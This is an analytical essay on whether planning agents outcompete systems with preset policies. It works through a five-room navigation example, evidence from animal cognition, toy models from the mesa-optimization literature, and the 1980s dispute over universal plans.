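# Why agents that plan should be expected to outcompete systems that do not

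## What planning is, and what selection acts on

A system plans by predicting the consequences of several possible courses of action and taking the one it predicts will go best. It makes these predictions using an internal representation called a *world model*. A chess player who thinks through the replies to a few candidate moves before choosing one is planning, and so is a delivery robot that compares two routes on its map. Much behaviour does not involve planning. A moth steers by a light and a commuter takes the usual exit without comparing options, because evolution has already established the moth's response and practice the commuter's.

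Evolution and practice are both forms of *selection*, which here means any process that keeps or strengthens what performed well. Selection works on situations that have already occurred. A planner may act well in a situation for which no ready-made response exists, which is why agents that plan should outcompete systems that do not. The strength of this idea depends on the meanings of "planning" and "outcompete", and writers on the subject have used both words in more than one sense.

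### Five rooms and a shut door

Suppose an animal or robot lives in five rooms. It sleeps in room A and finds food in room E. The short route from A to E goes through B, the long route goes through C and then D, and there are no other doors. Every door has always been open, but one morning someone shuts the door between B and E.

What the animal does next depends on its *policy*, the rule that gives an action for each situation, whether the system stores the rule or computes each action afresh. The simplest kind is a table: in A, go to B; in B, go to E; in C, go to D; in D, go to E. If natural selection built this table into the animal, or an engineer typed it into the robot, it is a *preset policy*, one that earlier selection or learning fixed and that the system follows without comparing predicted consequences. The entry for B is still "go to E", so the animal keeps pushing at the shut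 door. A larger table could have a line for "in B, with the door to E shut", but selection has had no opportunity to favour such a line if no ancestor ever met a shut door, and the number of lines grows quickly with the number of doors.

Another animal has learned its way about by trial and error. For each exit from each room it keeps a number, its estimate of the reward that lies in that direction. Such a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation promises is a *value function*, and learning of this sort is *model-free*: the animal learns which actions pay without learning how the rooms connect. Let the food be worth 1, and let each further step away from it take off a tenth of the value. After enough trips the exit from B to E has a value of 1, the exit from A to B has 0.9, and the exits from A to C and from B back to A both have 0.81. The animal always takes the exit with the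 highest number. After each move it shifts that number halfway towards what the move turned out to be worth, which is any food it got plus nine tenths of the best number in the room where it now stands. (This is Q-learning, a standard model-free method.)

On the morning the door is shut, this animal pushes at it five times before the value of that exit falls below the value of turning back. It then returns to A. The value of going from A to B has not yet fallen, so it walks straight back to B. In all, it pushes at the door six times and returns to A three times before it sets off through C.

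An animal with a map of the rooms needs to push the shut door only once. It removes the door from its map, tries out sequences of moves on what remains, finds the route back through A, C and D, and walks it. The food is now four moves from B, so the animal must look at least four steps ahead. The number of steps a planner looks ahead is its *planning horizon*. Learning how the world responds and planning with the result is *model-based* learning. The advantage lasts only as long as the map is right. If the animal had never explored C and D, its map would contain no second route, and if someone had also shut the door between D and E, it would walk the whole way round without reaching the food. The difference between what a world model predicts and what happens is *model error*.

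De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*. They put rats, people in virtual reality and simulated learning agents into a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal, then removed sections of the floor to block the direct route. They tested 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. The model-free agents did worst. They stayed in the same part of the maze and often failed when the new route first led away from the goal. The model-based agents reached the goal more often than the other simulated agents, but they too made poor choices early on. Their map was out of date and they had no stored values to use instead, so they had to explore before they could plan usefully again.

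### Broad and narrow senses of planning

Many designs fall between acting from habit and planning with a map. de Cothi and colleagues also simulated an agent that uses a successor representation. For each place, it stores a prediction of which places it will go on to visit, and it combines this with a separately learned reward for each place to get values without searching. Its early errors in each new layout were much like those of the model-free agents, but it adapted faster. It also matched the humans and rats best, giving the most likely account of 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials.

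Dyna, a family of designs that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, combines trial-and-error learning and planning in a different way. A single process does both, working alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. In the five rooms, an animal of this type could push once at the shut door, then use its map to simulate moving through the rooms and lower the value it assigns to going from A to B before walking back to A.

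Planning comes in degrees, so one has to choose where the word stops applying. *P₂B*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar on the goals that planners tend to share, applies it very broadly. Its central case is the definition given at the start, but it also counts "following a bag of heuristics that approximates it". A system may even consist entirely of heuristics, provided that it behaves, in some relevant class of environments, as if it were calculating consequences and picking the best. One reader objected that an optimal policy could in principle be stored in a table, and that a table cannot get better at planning. Another replied that under so broad a definition, anything that acts like a planner is one, including a table.

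On that reading, the first animal becomes a planner as soon as its table happens to contain the right line for the shut door. This makes the thesis easier to defend, because whenever a preset policy does well somewhere new, its success can be attributed to its having approximated planning there, and no experiment could find a successful system that did not plan. But the thesis then amounts to little more than the undisputed claim that systems that behave like good planners do better than systems that behave worse. Kokotajlo and Kumar concede a related charge, that their claim about the shared goals of planners is close to true by definition, and they defend the framing as a useful foundation for thinking about agency. It may be useful for that, but it does not help us find out whether planning gives a system an advantage.

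In the narrow sense, which this report uses from here on, a system plans only if it uses a world model while choosing to predict where several courses of action lead, and its choice depends on those predictions. The search need not be exhaustive, and a planner may use heuristics to decide which options to consider. An experimenter can remove planning in this sense, for example by stripping the search out of a Go program while leaving its trained network in place, and see how much worse the program plays. One can also give the program longer on the same position, without further training, and see whether its move improves. In a footnote to their essay, Kokotajlo and Kumar say they suspect that replacing parts of the calculation with heuristics shrinks the range of environments in which a system still behaves like a planner. This is a caveat under the broad definition of planning, but under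 the narrow one it is a large part of the thesis, and people can measure it.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways a system can arrive at a response. In *direct optimisation*, the system computes the best response when it meets a situation. In *amortised optimisation*, it applies a mapping from situations to answers that it learned beforehand. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation but each use takes little, so amortised optimisation saves computation overall if the mapping is used enough times.

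The distinction comes from statistics, and Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, had already written it down as two different objectives. Without the probabilistic machinery it looks like this. Let $J(s,x)$ measure how well a choice $x$ serves in situation $s$. A direct optimiser solves

$$x^*(s) = \arg\max_x J(s,x)$$

again for every situation it meets. An amortised optimiser solves a single problem in advance,

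$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[J(s, f_\phi(s))\big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of situations it trains on and $f_\phi$ is a function, typically a neural network with weights $\phi$, that turns a situation into a choice. Situations outside $D$ play no part in the second formula. What the network does in them depends entirely on how well it generalises. The first formula has a weakness of its own, which is that a real planner does not know $J$. It has to estimate $J$ from its world model, and if the model is wrong it will search diligently for the best answer to the wrong problem.

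Planning is thus a form of direct optimisation, and a preset policy is usually the product of amortised optimisation. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the two as mapping "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)" onto model-based and model-free learning respectively. The match is imperfect partly because a system could amortise whole sequences of actions, as Millidge and colleagues point out. They compare these sequences to fixed action patterns in animals, which are stereotyped routines that run to the end once triggered. An animal that wakes in A and always runs "through B, then on to E" as one unit is not planning, even though it has a plan in the everyday sense.

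According to Millidge, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas one that amortises would have to train on millions of games but could then choose a move with one pass through its network. Search works less well when there are very many possible actions, chance plays a large part, or much of the situation is hidden. This is why most strong systems that search are hybrids. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a learned policy to suggest moves worth examining and a learned value function to judge positions without playing them out. Millidge thinks people are hybrids too, mostly amortised on familiar tasks and able to plan when a task is new and they have the energy for it.

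He also argues that the two methods would differ even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the best solution, while the amortised one would find only the best summary of the solutions in its data. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, doubted that this holds for learning by trial and error, where extra computing power mostly goes to gathering more experience. The data therefore grow with the budget, and a learner that had visited every situation would meet nothing new. The objection seems right for this kind of learning, so the case for planning rests on situations that training did not reach, however large the budget.

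The narrow definition is hard to apply, because behaviour alone will often not settle whether a system meets it, and one has to look inside the system or interfere with it. In the same discussion, one reader took language models' skill at imitating purposeful people as a sign that something close to search happens inside them. Another answered that training on such a scale could instead have produced heuristics that merely look purposeful, without any search.

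### Three claims about planners

Even once planning is defined, "planners outcompete systems that do not plan" can mean several things. *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) argues that agents are useful for a wide range of tasks, that AI agents will eventually outcompete humans equipped with AI tools, and that a process which selects only for power and generality will end up producing agents. Kokotajlo defines an agent as a planner coupled to a learner in a loop that gathers ever more data and resources, so his claims are about more than planning. He explains both the usefulness of agents and their emergence from training by saying that agency works. He calls this an empirical claim about our world and admits that he has "nothing like a proof or decisive empirical study". However, one of the three claims could be true while another is false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence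 for another.

The performance claim is that in some environments, such as the one with the shut door, a planner does better than a system with a preset policy. There are exceptions even in these environments. Kokotajlo notes that a system which only imitates the successes of others can behave remarkably like a planner where it has good examples to copy. For example, an animal that follows a better-informed neighbour through C and D will get the food.

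The competition claim is that planners beat rivals for something scarce. Suppose two animals live in the five rooms, and one portion of food appears at E each morning. As long as the doors stay open, the animal with the table reaches the food first because it runs straight there while the animal with the map is still comparing routes. If someone shuts a door once a year, the planner eats on that day and goes hungry on all the others. It would do better to follow a habit on ordinary mornings and consult the map only when the habit fails, but then the winner is a hybrid that has to maintain both the habit and the map.

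The discovery claim is that a given selection process will find a planner. A planner might beat every rival and still never appear. Planning requires both a map and the ability to search it, and an animal gains little from either one alone, so a process that works by small improvements may need each part to be useful for some other reason first.

Whether a process produces planners depends on what it changes and how fast. Natural selection changes how common genes are in a population, one generation at a time. It receives very little information, because each life yields roughly one result, the number of surviving offspring, which doesn't separate the good decisions in that life from the bad ones. But genes can build a brain that forms maps, so natural selection can favour mechanisms that work out responses as well as the responses themselves.

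Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, alters the network's weights. It calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the result on the examples just processed, makes all the changes at once, and can repeat this many thousands of times a day. It is far quicker than evolution and uses more information about which changes help, but it also moves by small steps, and it works within an architecture that someone has already chosen. Millidge thought it would be hard for training to build a powerful search inside networks that pass each input through a fixed number of layers. One of his readers found this too confident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

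Competition between products works over months and years by changing which systems people keep using and what companies build next, not by changing any one product internally. Engineers create the variants, and they can add a search procedure to a trained network in a single release, without going through a series of half-useful stages. The discovery claim is therefore easiest to believe for this kind of selection, since only one company has to build a planner and enough customers have to prefer it.

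## The argument from situations selection has not seen

Several writers have argued, in different ways, that planners do well where no ready-made response exists. Not all of them meant planning in the narrow sense, and some of their reasons apply just as well to simpler systems.

### Four versions of the argument

The biologist Richard Dawkins made a version of this argument in chapter 4 of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which the blogger swap quotes at length in *Book Notes* (2021). Genes act by controlling how cells make proteins, and building an embryo that way takes months, but an animal has only a fraction of a second to move when an owl attacks. Dawkins compares genes to a civilisation in a science-fiction story, 200 light years away, that sends Earth instructions for building a computer. Its members cannot steer the computer because each message would take two centuries to arrive, so they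 have to put everything it will need into the original program without knowing the conditions on Earth. They also cannot list a response to every situation, just as a chess programmer cannot list a good move for every position. The programmer can only supply the rules, some specific knowledge and some general hints.

The argument so far supports having a nervous system, but one with only reflexes would be enough. Dawkins gets to planning when he discusses simulation. A person facing a difficult decision imagines what would happen under each alternative, using a model of the few things that seem relevant. Dawkins thinks animals that can do this are ahead of animals that learn only by trial and error, because trials take time and energy and errors are often fatal.

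*The Role of Language in Intelligence*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), ranks creatures by how they arrive at their behaviour. Natural selection has fixed the behaviour of *Darwinian* creatures. *Skinnerian* creatures try actions out and repeat the ones that work. *Popperian* creatures discard the worst options in thought before trying any, which, in the words of the philosopher Karl Popper, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Gregorian* creatures also think with tools and words that others have made. Dennett regards a fixed design as a bet that the environment will be as the design requires. His favourite illustration is an experiment in which the researcher Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

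In Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes systems that choose actions by forecasting their consequences from *pseudoconsequentialist* systems, which only behave as if they did. His main example of a pseudoconsequentialist system is natural selection. Spiders whose webs caught prey left more descendants, so spiders' webs now look as though somebody had foreseen the prey. The difference shows only when the environment changes, as it did when people started using birth control, which was absent from the environment that had shaped their genes.

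Birth control is a good example of selection lagging behind, but it complicates the case that planners win. People who use it plan well, but for goals that no longer lead to more children. People evolved to pursue goals such as food and sex rather than reproduction itself, and a planner pursues whatever goals it has. A planner may therefore do better by its own standards in a new environment and still lose the biological competition.

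The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) that nature cannot prepare organisms for every contingency, and that it instead builds some of them as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation and monitor whether this is working. He distinguishes four kinds of such agency, from the goal-directed agency of early vertebrates to the shared agency of early humans. A passage from the book, quoted in emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, explains that scientists infer agency when an organism acts flexibly towards its goal even in novel contexts. This is a sensible way to find agents, but if scientists recognise agents by their ability to cope with novelty, then that ability follows from the criterion and is not a discovery about agents.

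### The argument in five premises

In the argument below, a situation is *novel* if it differs, in a way that changes which action is best, from the situations that selection or learning acted on. The argument uses "planning" in the narrow sense.

1. Selection fixes responses in advance, using situations that have already occurred.
2. Some later situations are novel.
3. A planner evaluates actions in the situation it is in.
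4. Knowledge of how the world works carries over to novel situations better than stored responses do.
5. What the planner gains in novel situations exceeds the cost of planning.

If all five hold in some environment, planners will do better there than systems with preset policies.

Selection by definition fixes a preset policy in advance, but the policy can be very general. Scientific American gives the example of omnivores, which have a wider range of basic movements because their ancestors had to switch between many foods. An animal with many such movements can act usefully in many places where none of its ancestors lived. Selection also fixes much of the planner in advance, including its senses, its goals and the machinery it uses to learn a world model.

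Situations that differ from past ones in ways that matter to an animal are rarer than situations that merely differ. No two mornings on a river are alike, but a beaver can ignore most of the differences. The sound of running water is usually a good enough guide to where a dam needs mud, and beavers only encounter that sound from loudspeakers in experiments. Dennett agrees that fixed routines can be astonishingly successful where the environment is simple and regular. He thinks a different design becomes advantageous as surroundings grow more complex and less predictable. He compares it to a commando team in which every member knows as much as possible about the whole mission and can improvise when something goes wrong. Species differ in how complex and unpredictable their surroundings are, so the second premise is true for some animals and close to false for others.

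A planner, by definition, evaluates actions in its present situation. An animal that learns by trial and error does this too, and because it tests actions in the world itself, its evaluations contain no model error. The planner differs in that it evaluates actions before taking them, but it has to rely on a model, which can be wrong.

Planning takes time and energy, and an animal has to maintain the brain tissue for it even on days when nothing new happens. The animal under Dawkins' owl would die if it stopped to compare options. Roughly, planning is worthwhile when the fraction of situations that are novel, multiplied by the average gain from planning in them, exceeds the average loss from planning across all situations. If one situation in a hundred is novel, the average gain in novel situations has to be more than a hundred times that average loss.

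The size of that gain depends on how well the planner's knowledge applies to the novel situation. If it doesn't apply, planning produces no gain to offset the resources it uses, however few those are and however often novel situations arise. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

### Does knowledge carry over?

Popperian creatures need what Dennett calls an inner environment, in which the actions that look good are mostly the ones that would turn out well in reality. It must contain a great deal of information about the outer environment, he writes, because nothing else "(except magic)" could make testing actions in thought worthwhile. The information doesn't have to come from a replica. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett notes that pilots can learn safely from a flight simulator, but that a book explaining what might happen in the cockpit would also be far better than trial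 and error in the sky. In both cases, the information has to be accurate and relevant to the world the pilot will probably meet.

A planner therefore also assumes that the world still works as it did when the planner, or its ancestors, acquired the information in its world model. For the fourth premise to be true, this assumption must usually be safer than the one built into a stored response.

One reason to think so is that a single fact about the world affects many responses. The five rooms described earlier have five doors, and each can be open or shut, so there are 32 possible arrangements. A table that told the animal what to do from each of the four rooms without food, under every arrangement, would need 128 lines, while a map needs only five entries, one for each door. When someone shuts a door, only that door's entry becomes wrong. If the food moves from E to D, the map of the doors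 is still correct, but an animal that relies on learned values will keep walking to E until it unlearns them.

This advantage depends on parts of the world changing separately. If someone rearranged all the doors overnight, or replaced them with one-way doors, the animal with the map would know hardly more than the others and might waste time on plans that no longer worked.

A planner also needs to know what would follow from an action it has never taken, and an animal can know a lot about its world without knowing this. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, discusses an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall to the ground. It may learn to expect fruit whenever the wind blows, and may even learn to predict which fruit will fall in how strong a wind. But to realize that it could shake the branch itself, it has to understand that the branch's movement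 makes the fruit fall. He cites a 2014 experiment that posed a comparable problem with a puzzle box, in which two-year-old children saw what they could do and New Caledonian crows did not.

Stored responses carry over to new situations better than the five rooms suggest. Godfrey-Smith describes bees that had learned to choose the larger of two objects. Given a new pair, they chose the larger one again, even when the smaller one looked more like the object rewarded in training. Bees can do this without predicting any consequences, because they stored a rule about relative size rather than a response to a particular object. Dennett similarly considers simple neural networks that learn from reinforcement excellent at recognising patterns and generalising from them.

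Both kinds of system generalise, but the fourth premise is that planners generalise further. This is plausible when a change leaves most of the relevant facts the same and the planner knows those facts in a form that lets it predict the effects of its own actions. In other cases there is no general reason to believe it, and one would have to test planners and non-planners on the same changes to find out.

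### Coping with novelty without a plan

The argument has so far compared planners with preset policies, which is the easiest comparison for planners to win. Kokotajlo sorts ways of choosing an action into levels, in an order inspired by Dennett's but with imitation as a separate level:

1. do what worked for your ancestors;
2. do what worked for you in the past;
3. do what worked for others like you in similar situations;
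4. do what worked in your head when you imagined various plans.

(Two further levels concern learning how to think, rather than what to do.) In Kokotajlo's view, each level takes more computation than the one before but, done right, is more powerful and more general. However, he leaves it as an exercise for the reader to explain why planning is more general than imitation. A defender of planning has to explain this, because an animal that learns or imitates can also cope with situations its ancestors never met.

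A machine that does not plan can also cope with new situations. The governor of a steam engine, which Dawkins uses as an example of a machine with a goal, has a pair of balls that whirl round with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close the steam valve, and as it slows down, they drop and open the valve. If someone attaches a load that nobody thought of when the engine was built, the governor adjusts the steam without representing the load. Feedback control of this kind handles any disturbance that causes an error the system can sense, provided that its usual correction still reduces the error.

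Trial and error handles many other changes, often faster than its name implies. Rats that fall ill just once after eating something avoid its taste from then on. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, describes this kind of learning as a simple substitute for a fuller model of the world, easy to fool because it depends so heavily on smell. He places it between blind trial and error and testing actions in thought, and says that his four creatures were always caricatures of real minds.

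Imitation takes even less effort for the imitator, who gets the result of another animal's trials without having to make them. Scientific American mentions a troop of monkeys in Japan in which one inventive female solved a problem and the others copied her. Godfrey-Smith argues that imitation ranks neither above nor below planning. He thinks learning abilities form something like a ladder up to trial-and-error learning, since the animals that can learn this way all seem to be capable of simpler associative learning too. Beyond that point, the abilities to imitate, make maps, handle abstract relations and reason about causes seem to form a network, and an animal may have one without the others. Researchers have reported imitation even in red-footed tortoises and stingrays, which are not very social.

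These alternatives considerably weaken the case for planning. If feedback, trial and error, and imitation together handle most novel situations using fewer resources than planning would, planners have an advantage only in the remaining ones.

### Where the alternatives fail

The obvious reply is that each alternative fails under some conditions. Feedback control fails when the system has to move away from its goal to reach it, as the animal in room B does when it turns back towards A. It also fails when the damage is done before there is an error to sense. Trial and error is useless when the first mistake is fatal. Imitation requires somebody who has already found the answer, and there may be no such person even in a large and sociable group if conditions have just changed for everyone.

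A 1989 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which Godfrey-Smith summarises, shows how the last two limits interact. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that the right behaviour earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none, and that learning by trial and error always finds the right one but uses up 3 points. In one generation out of ten, conditions change and all the old behaviour becomes wrong. Animals that learn for themselves always end up with 7 points. An animal that copies a random member of the previous generation loses no points to learning, and while copiers are rare it is right except just after a change, so it averages 9. Copiers therefore spread. But as they become more common, they copy one another more often, and outdated behaviour lasts longer after each change. With these numbers, the population settles at about three-quarters copiers, who by then also average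 7. Rogers showed that the population as a whole is then no better off than if every animal had learned by trial and error.

Suppose we add a single planner that loses 0.5 by thinking and whose world model gives it the right answer four times out of five. It averages 7.5 and does better than everyone else. If its model is right only three times out of five, it does worse than the others even if thinking takes nothing away, since it can average no more than 6. Now suppose that some trials are fatal, so that the average loss from trial and error rises from 3 to 6. Learners then average 4, copiers settle at the same average, and the planner with the poor model beats both with 5.5. This assumes that the planner's wrong answers gain nothing but do no harm. If they can kill it too, it needs a better model. The reply is therefore right that dangerous errors and scarce examples favour planners, but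 how much they do so again depends on how often the planner's knowledge gives the right answer in conditions it has not met.

There seems to be no count of how often animals face situations where planning would help more than instinct or learning, but there are reasons to expect that it is not very often. Selection can build a preset response, such as a fear of heights, to a danger that kills many animals in every generation. If a danger is new but does not kill at once, a quick learner can survive it and avoid it afterwards. That leaves dangers that are both new and deadly, and problems so recent that no neighbour has solved them. These are presumably uncommon in a stable habitat and more common for animals that move into new territory, or whose predators and prey keep changing their behaviour. Even then, the planner needs some way of knowing about a danger it has never experienced, for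 example from having seen a branch break under a heavier animal.

The spread of these abilities among animals gives a rough indication. Godfrey-Smith, citing a 2013 review of invertebrate learning, notes that researchers have found simple associative learning in almost every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including in a worm with 302 neurons. Trial-and-error learning is patchier. Bees, crabs and crickets can do it, but there are no reports of it in spiders or wasps. Godfrey-Smith is confident that people can run through actions in thought, and thinks some other mammals and some birds might be able to. Dennett has sometimes counted fish among his Popperian creatures too, because they do not try new actions blindly. Under the narrow definition of planning, Godfrey-Smith is right to object that any animal whose experience influences what it tries first would pass that test,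 even if it cannot assess consequences internally.

If only a few kinds of animal plan, planning may seldom give a net advantage, or evolution may seldom discover it. Dennett gives a reason to think planning is hard for evolution to discover. He argues that once a lineage has solved a problem with fixed routines, evolution can fine-tune them but cannot easily replace them, and a major revision would require adding a new level of control on top. Beavers, for example, may be stuck with their way of building dams even if a better one exists. So even if most animals don't plan, that is weak evidence about how well a planner would do in their place.

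## Models of when choosing at run time beats a preset policy

Once a planner exists, it is worth having if it gains more in novel situations than it loses by planning everywhere else. This rule leaves out the selection needed to produce the planner, which could have improved a preset policy instead. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes a small model that compares these two uses of selection. The paper is about machine learning ("mesa-optimizer" is its term for a learned system that itself searches through options), but the arithmetic also applies to evolution.

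### Bits of optimisation

One *bit of optimisation* halves the set of options that remain. Picking out a single policy from 1,024 takes ten bits, because ten halvings of 1,024 leave one. Narrowing the set to the best four takes eight. Guaranteeing a given level of performance in an environment requires ruling out every policy that falls below it, which takes some minimum number of bits. Selection can apply these bits in advance, by choosing among policies, or the system it produces can apply them while acting, by choosing among actions. An animal that compares eight routes and takes the best has applied three bits itself.

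Suppose situations come in $N$ kinds, and each kind needs a completely different policy. Selection has $P$ bits available, a number that in machine learning should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It takes $f(x)$ of them to produce a system that applies $x$ bits itself in each situation it meets. The other $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning preset responses, and since no response is any use in two kinds of situation, each kind gets only one $N$th of them. The system's own $x$ bits all go to the situation it is in. The total applied in each situation is therefore

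$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad f(x) \le P.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$, so adding to the system's own search is worthwhile until one more bit of search would take $N$ bits of selection to produce.

For illustration, take $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. The best $x$ is then $N/20$, up to a limit of 10, where producing the search uses all of the $P$ available to selection.

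| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best $x$ | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

Search adds one per cent to the total when there are 20 kinds of situation and doubles it when there are 200. Beyond that, the preset policy keeps getting worse while the system that searches continues to perform as before.

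The choice of $f$ matters a good deal. Under $10x^2$ a very small amount of search is almost free, so a little of it always pays. A planner needs both a map and a way of searching it before it gains anything, which suggests adding a fixed amount to $f$. If that amount is 100 bits, search makes things worse until there are more than about 63 kinds of situation. With 20 kinds, the best system that searches gets 45.5 bits against 50 for the preset policy. (Whether training by small steps could ever get past that fixed amount is a separate question.)

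Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and list several of its assumptions. These include that $f$ does not depend on $N$, which they justify on the grounds that a search procedure looks much the same wherever it runs, and that the system has enough computing power to apply its $x$ bits. The model also assumes that a bit of search is as useful as a bit of selection, which is false if the system ranks its options with a wrong world model. The $x$ bits need not come from planning. An animal that tries eight exits in turn and keeps to the best has also applied three bits, so the model supports choosing at run time in general, not planning in particular.

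### A game without regularities

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that each kind of situation needs its own policy. An invented game illustrates a world where this is true. A *hash function* is a fixed calculation that scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one letter gives an unrecognisably different output. In each round, the player sees a new random string and has to find a number to add to the end of it so that the hash function's output begins with ten binary zeros. Each number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. For a good hash function, nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another, and the answer to one round doesn't help in the next.

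A player that knows the function can calculate the result of each number before submitting one, and it finds a winner after about a thousand calculations on average. This is planning in the narrow sense, one step ahead with a perfect world model. A preset policy wins about one round in 1,024 unless it has stored an answer for that round's string, and there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible strings if each is 64 bits long.

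One reply is that heuristics work much better on realistic tasks than on hash functions. People design hash functions to destroy the regularities that heuristics depend on, but nobody designs rivers or roads that way. A heuristic learned on the road therefore carries over to similar cases, as when a driver who has learned to brake for lorries also brakes for a van.

The toy model can include such regularities. Suppose the 200 kinds of situation fall into 20 groups, and one policy serves for a whole group. Then $N$ is effectively 20, and the advantage of search shrinks from five bits to half a bit. Or suppose the situations overlap only partly, and selection can use 40 bits on rules that help in all 200. The preset policy then reaches 40 + 960/200 = 44.8 bits in each situation, and the system that searches reaches 49.8. The difference is still five bits, but it no longer matters for a task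 that needs only 30, such as tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules. A task that needs 48 bits still requires search. Regularities therefore help preset policies a great deal, but search keeps its advantage where a task requires more than the shared rules provide.

### Writing the policy down

The model counts the bits that selection has to supply, but one can also count how much the finished system has to store. The table for the five rooms had only 128 lines because there were five doors and the food stayed in one place. If a door may join any two rooms and the food may be in any room, five rooms have ten possible doors, which can be open or shut in 1,024 arrangements. For each arrangement, the table needs a line for each of the 20 ways to place the animal and the food in different rooms, which makes 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 lines. Ten rooms have 45 possible doors,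 and the same calculation gives 90 × $2^{45}$, or about $3 \times 10^{15}$ lines.

The planner's map grows from ten entries to 45, but its search procedure stays the same size. The search starts at the food, marks the rooms next to it, then the rooms next to those, and stops when it reaches the animal. In ten rooms it never has to check more than 90 exits. Nearly every line of the table would go unused, because an animal that met a new arrangement of the 45 doors every second would need more than a million years to see them all. The planner works out a route only when the animal meets an arrangement.

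Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that searches as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out, because selection only has to encode a way of finding that policy. In their example, the route through a long and complicated maze takes a lot of space to write down, but a program that solves mazes in general is fairly short because it takes the details of the maze from its input. A process that favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze. This pressure may be strong in evolution, which selects DNA and so shapes the brain only indirectly. Deep learning sets each weight directly and lacks this particular pressure towards compression, though it has others, such as the limited size of the network.

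A preference for speed works against search, since a stored answer is quicker to use. Compression also favors search only when the answers have a pattern to compress. A system that has to learn random labels for random pictures gains nothing from searching, because no general procedure would yield the labels.

Comparing a planner with a table overstates the planner's advantage, because a policy need not be written out line by line. One rule, such as "If the food is in the next room and the door is open, go there," replaces a large part of the table. In the late 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about how much such rules could accomplish.

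### The dispute over universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed having a planning program construct in advance one *universal plan* that covers every situation a robot might face. The robot would then only have to sense its situation and take the action listed for it, whatever accidents or sabotage had occurred. Schoppers held that such a plan could represent every ordinary plan compactly.

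Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied in 1989 that the plan would usually be far too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, which is close to what this report calls a preset policy. A robot with $n$ on-off sensors can be in $2^n$ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act in each one, there are $2^{2^n}$ different universal plans, which is more than four billion with five sensors. An engineer could build a plan as an electronic circuit of two-input gates. There are 16 types of these gates, and each input comes from a sensor or another gate, so only a limited number of circuits have $g$ gates. For there to be as many circuits as plans, $g$ has to be on the order of $2^n$. A typical universal plan therefore roughly doubles in size with every extra sensor.

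Ginsberg also doubted that useful plans would fare any better than typical ones. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders about knocking over a robot's blocks, and argued that the robot should have its responses ready. Ginsberg pointed out that a person whose block keeps moving would soon do something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and that the right choice might depend on whose baby it was. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move. He concluded that an agent has "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

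Chapman (1989) answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, since a typical function of a million pixels needs an astronomically large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a system can exploit. Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (about 360,000) situations. In one day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. He ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them using a decision circuit of 152 gates.

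Blockhead manages this with a few markers that it moves around the scene. It puts one on a block, moves it down to the table and then as far right as it will go, which brings it to the bottom of the stack to copy. It finds another block with the same label, clears away whatever is on top, puts the block in place and moves the first marker up by one. It has no world model. It never records what was on top of a block, since that goes on the table in any case, so it treats enormous numbers of arrangements as the same situation. The example somewhat favors Chapman's side, because the visual part of the program read the blocks' positions straight from the simulation. But it shows that the number of possible situations is a poor guide to how large a policy has to be.

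Ginsberg also raised a problem with his own argument. A computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so if most functions from situations to actions need an enormous circuit, no planner of reasonable size can compute them either. He answered that people do solve problems by figuring out what to do, so a machine presumably could too, provided the world is predictable. That is sensible, but it means that planners and compact preset policies both depend on regularities in the world, and we cannot tell by counting functions which makes better use of them.

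In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later calculated how much a world's structure can shrink a reaction plan. Ginsberg's estimate treats the sensors as independent, but in a world of blocks most combinations of readings cannot occur. $N$ blocks have roughly $N^N$ states, while Schoppers's universal plans grow only as $N^3$. For nine blocks, $N^N$ is about 387 million and $N^3$ is 729. He attributed the smaller size to variables, which let one rule refer to "the block on top of the one I need", whichever block that is.

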